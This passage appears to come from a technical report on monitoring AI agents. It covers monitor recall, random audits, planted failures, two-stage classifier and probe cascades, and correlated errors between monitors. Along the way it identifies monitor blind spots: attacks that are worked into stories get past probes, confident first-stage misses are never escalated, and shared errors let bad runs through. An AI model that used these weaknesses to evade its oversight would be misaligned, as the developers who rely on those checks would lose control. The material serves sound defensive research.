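The share of harmful outputs the monitor catches depends mostly on the score it uses. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, reports results for a tolerance of 20%. The monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in a dataset that the scoring model was specially trained for. In a second dataset, scored by a general-purpose safety model, it caught 32%, while a more complex method using the same scores caught 54%.

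Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the external scoring model with a signal that needs no extra computation, the probabilities that the answering model gave to its own tokens. On mathematics problems, with a tolerance of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%. But nobody had trained those probabilities to signal errors, and LaSeR's trained token score came close to a large reward model on similar problems. The drop therefore suggests training such a signal rather than avoiding it.

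### What random audits can find

In the example, 20 of the 98,921 unflagged runs are bad. Auditing 421 unflagged runs at random each day therefore finds 0.085 bad runs a day on average, or about one every 12 days.

On most days the audits find no bad runs, but the developer learns very little from this. If $n$ audits find none, the share of unflagged runs that are bad could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 421 audits this is 0.7%, or about 700 of the day's unflagged runs. The agent does only 100 bad runs a day, so the audits could easily find none even if the signal had missed all of them.

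Pooling audits over many days helps, but slowly. To show that the signal misses fewer than 20 runs a day, the developer would need about 14,800 audits in a row without finding a missed run, which takes 35 days. Even if the signal missed only 10 runs a day, the chance of finding none in those 35 days would be just 22%. The developer may well have updated the model by then, and would have to start again.

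Random audits work much better for common failures than for rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes random audits to check whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce for them. If people would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Having the same chance of finding at least one of the 20 misses among 98,921 runs takes about 22,800 audits, or 54 days.

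Random audits are also a poor way to catch bad runs. Under the bell-curve assumption, a developer who lowered the threshold and used the 421 reviews to check the additional flags would catch about 3.5 more bad runs a day, some 40 times as many as the audits find. Some random audits are still worth doing because they can catch a kind of failure that the signal scores as perfectly safe, which a slightly lower threshold would miss. But random audits alone cannot certify a signal for rare events.

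Suppose an update breaks the signal, so that it catches no misbehavior but still raises its usual false alarms. Reviewers would see the number of genuine flags drop from 80 a day to none, but they would see the same drop if the agent had stopped misbehaving. Random audits would eventually show which had happened, but even if the signal were missing 100 bad runs a day, the audits would find only about one every two days.

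### Planting known failures

A developer can estimate the signal's recall much faster by planting known bad runs among the ordinary ones. If the signal catches 80 of 100 planted runs, its recall on runs of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Reviewers would have to read all 100,000 of a day's runs to collect 100 natural bad ones.

Planted errors also reveal misses that don't show up in the overall statistics. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a monitoring method on synthetic bundles of financial audit documents. Twenty bundles were clean, and 100 others each contained one planted error. The faulty bundles were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones, which the researchers could establish only because they knew where the errors were.

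The need for planted cases grows as the model improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where success requires two things, such as a correct answer and the right format. Suppose that a verifier scores only the format, and the developer audits it by measuring how well it ranks successful outputs above failed ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

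Here $q$ is the share of failed outputs whose format is right. $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the format verifier separates successes from outputs with a bad format, the failures it is meant to detect. $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates successes from outputs with the right format but a wrong answer. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is about 0.5, because even a perfect format verifier cannot tell these two groups apart. As the model learns the format, $q$ approaches 1 and the measured AUROC falls towards 0.5, even though the verifier is no worse at checking format.

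Cieślak and Łubiński saw this happen on school mathematics problems. After training improved the model, the format verifier's measured AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.506. Its AUROC on actual format failures barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.995.

A developer who believed the lower figure might retrain a verifier that already worked. The researchers tried this on another task, where models designed software for processing heart recordings and a verifier checked whether each design met the device's speed and memory limits. Retraining on recent outputs, labelled only by overall success, cut the verifier's AUROC from 1.000 to between 0.52 and 0.91. When they instead labelled each design by whether it met the limits, and mixed in older outputs that still contained violations, the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

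Random sampling can't supply the missing failures. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of audits needed to find the same number of failures, and once the failures have disappeared, no number of audits is enough. In a test on short texts, a classifier trained with only eight examples of the relevant failure had an AUROC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 examples of the failure raised it to 0.606. A developer should therefore save every confirmed bad run for later tests and retraining.

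Planted cases cover only the failures that somebody has thought of or already seen. For a flag, the developer also has to set up situations that lead the agent to misbehave, because saved transcripts are a poor substitute.

### Two-stage systems in use

For large volumes of traffic, the second check is usually another model, and its price decides how the budget works out. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per run, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of runs goes on to the second, the average cost per run is

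$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

This is cheaper than running the second stage on everything only if the share that stops at the first stage, $1-e$, exceeds $c_1/c_2$. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the same rule for systems that try a cheap model before an expensive one. It warns that this share can drift down after launch until the arrangement costs more than it saves, so developers need to keep measuring it.

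Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report costs for several generations of Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Relative cost | Sent to second stage | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | none | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | none | 0.038% |
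| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The drop from 150 to 27.8 overstates the benefit of the two-stage design, because making the larger classifier more efficient accounts for a threefold reduction by itself. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the formula gives a total of $C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the larger one's compute. The first stage made up 77% of that total.

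A probe uses almost no compute, so with a probe as the first stage the formula gives about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Anthropic measured. A probe helps most when few cases go on to the second stage, because the first stage would otherwise use most of the compute. A trained token or flag could also serve as the first stage.

The design also tolerates a first stage that raises many false alarms. The probe flagged 5.5% of traffic for further checking, but the system refused only 0.05% of traffic, about one in 110 of the flagged cases. Users would not accept a system that refused everything the probe flagged.

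The cheapest system did not provide visibly weaker protection. People paid to break it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the version with two classifiers. These counts are too small to show that the cheapest system is safer.

Google DeepMind uses a similar design against requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. Software accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the savings are clear.

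Error rates differ widely between kinds of attack, which the average doesn't show. The probe missed 2.4% of requests disguised with well-known tricks but 42% of those that another model had worked into a story. Flash missed 8.7% and 21% of the same two groups. If the probe confidently scores a request as harmless, the request never reaches Flash, so Flash can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes. A developer should measure recall separately for each kind of attack before deciding how far to trust the first stage.

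### Whether the expensive check would help

Every bad run that the signal flags is worth sending to a perfect reviewer, but a real reviewer can fail on the same cases as the first stage, which wastes the money spent on the review. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, studied this problem in model routing, where software decides whether to pass a question from a small model to a large one. They used semantic entropy over ten of the small model's answers as the signal. They describe five ways to misjudge such a signal: leaving the target unclear, omitting a control for difficulty, using a benchmark with no room for improvement, hiding the cost of the signal, and generalising from one dataset.

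The signal's target matters because the large model can't correct every error the small model makes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the signal had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting the small model's errors but only 0.734 for predicting whether the large model would correct them. Both models failed on 43% of the problems. The small model's answers vary on those problems too, but passing them to the large model doesn't improve accuracy.

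Controlling for difficulty overturned one of the researchers' own results. On invented arithmetic problems, the signal detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but a rule that counted the digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling any model. On GSM8K, difficulty scored only 0.649, even though the researchers measured it from the steps in the official solution, which a real router would not have.

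Passing a question to the large model helps most at medium difficulty, because the small model can handle the easy questions and both models fail on the hardest. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore add a second version of the difficulty control, which scores each question by how often the large model was needed on others of similar difficulty. A signal has to beat the better of the two versions.

On some benchmarks, routing can add almost no accuracy over always using the large model. Even a perfect router improves accuracy only on questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. These made up 2.1% of the arithmetic problems and 8.8% of GSM8K. The researchers recommend checking this share before running a full experiment.

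The cost of the signal is easy to overlook when it comes from repeated sampling. If a large-model answer costs as much as $\gamma$ small-model answers, the signal needs $k$ samples, and a share $r$ of questions goes to the large model, routing costs $k + r\gamma$ per question. Always using the large model costs $\gamma$, so routing is cheaper only when

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

On GSM8K, the researchers estimated $\gamma$ at 12 from the sizes of the models. With ten samples and 56% of questions passed to the large model, routing was more accurate than the large model alone (52.8% against 48.4%) but used 16.7 units of compute instead of 12. With five samples, it used 11.6 units and was 52.0% accurate. Routing with a trained confidence signal that needed only one answer would use about 7.7 units, if the signal ranked the answers as well as sampling did.

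The danger of generalising from the arithmetic problems became clear when the researchers replaced sampling with a lookup of similar past questions. The lookup predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on the arithmetic problems but 0.518, close to chance, on GSM8K. The researchers had forecast this drop. Arithmetic problems that looked alike were also equally difficult, so the lookup was measuring difficulty, and they knew that GSM8K lacked this regularity.

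All five mistakes can also happen in monitoring. A flag might work no better than a rule that picks out long runs, or it might mostly mark runs that the reviewing model can't judge either.

### When two checks share their mistakes

A developer might hope to catch more bad runs by adding a second cheap signal and reviewing everything that either one flags. Suppose that each signal misses a share $m$ of bad runs and that the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$. The share that both miss is

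$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

In the example, where $m = 0.2$, the second signal would cut missed runs from 20 a day to 4 if the two signals miss runs independently ($\varphi = 0$), or leave them at 20 if both miss the same runs ($\varphi = 1$).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of correlation among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that $k$ such judges are worth is

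$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

If two monitors each missed 20% of bad runs and their errors had the same correlation of 0.39, about 10% of bad runs would get past both. That is half of what one monitor misses alone, but two and a half times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Judging sentences is a different task from monitoring agents, so a developer should measure the overlap on known bad runs instead of assuming the same correlation.

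Checks that work in different ways seem to overlap less. Cunningham, Wei and their Anthropic colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, and used less compute. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a flag and a monitor caught different cases.

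A second signal also brings its own false alarms. Two signals with independent errors and false positive rates of 1% would together flag about 2,080 runs a day, more than the 1,500 that the reviewers can read. The developer would have to lower both rates to about 0.7%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the pair would then catch 94 of the 100 bad runs, compared with 84 for one signal using all 1,500 reviews. The second signal would add nothing if its errors coincided completely with those of the first.

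Shared mistakes have a different effect when the second check is the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is a model that recognises 80% of bad runs. If its misses are independent of the signal's, it confirms 64 of the 80 bad runs that the signal flags. If its misses coincide with the signal's, it confirms all 80, but it also passes every bad run that the signal missed, so random audits that rely on it would never find a miss, however many the developer ran.

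Planted cases should therefore go through the reviewer as well as the signal, and some should be bad runs that the signal is known to miss. It also makes sense for people to read some of the audited runs, since they are less likely than another language model to share its blind spots.
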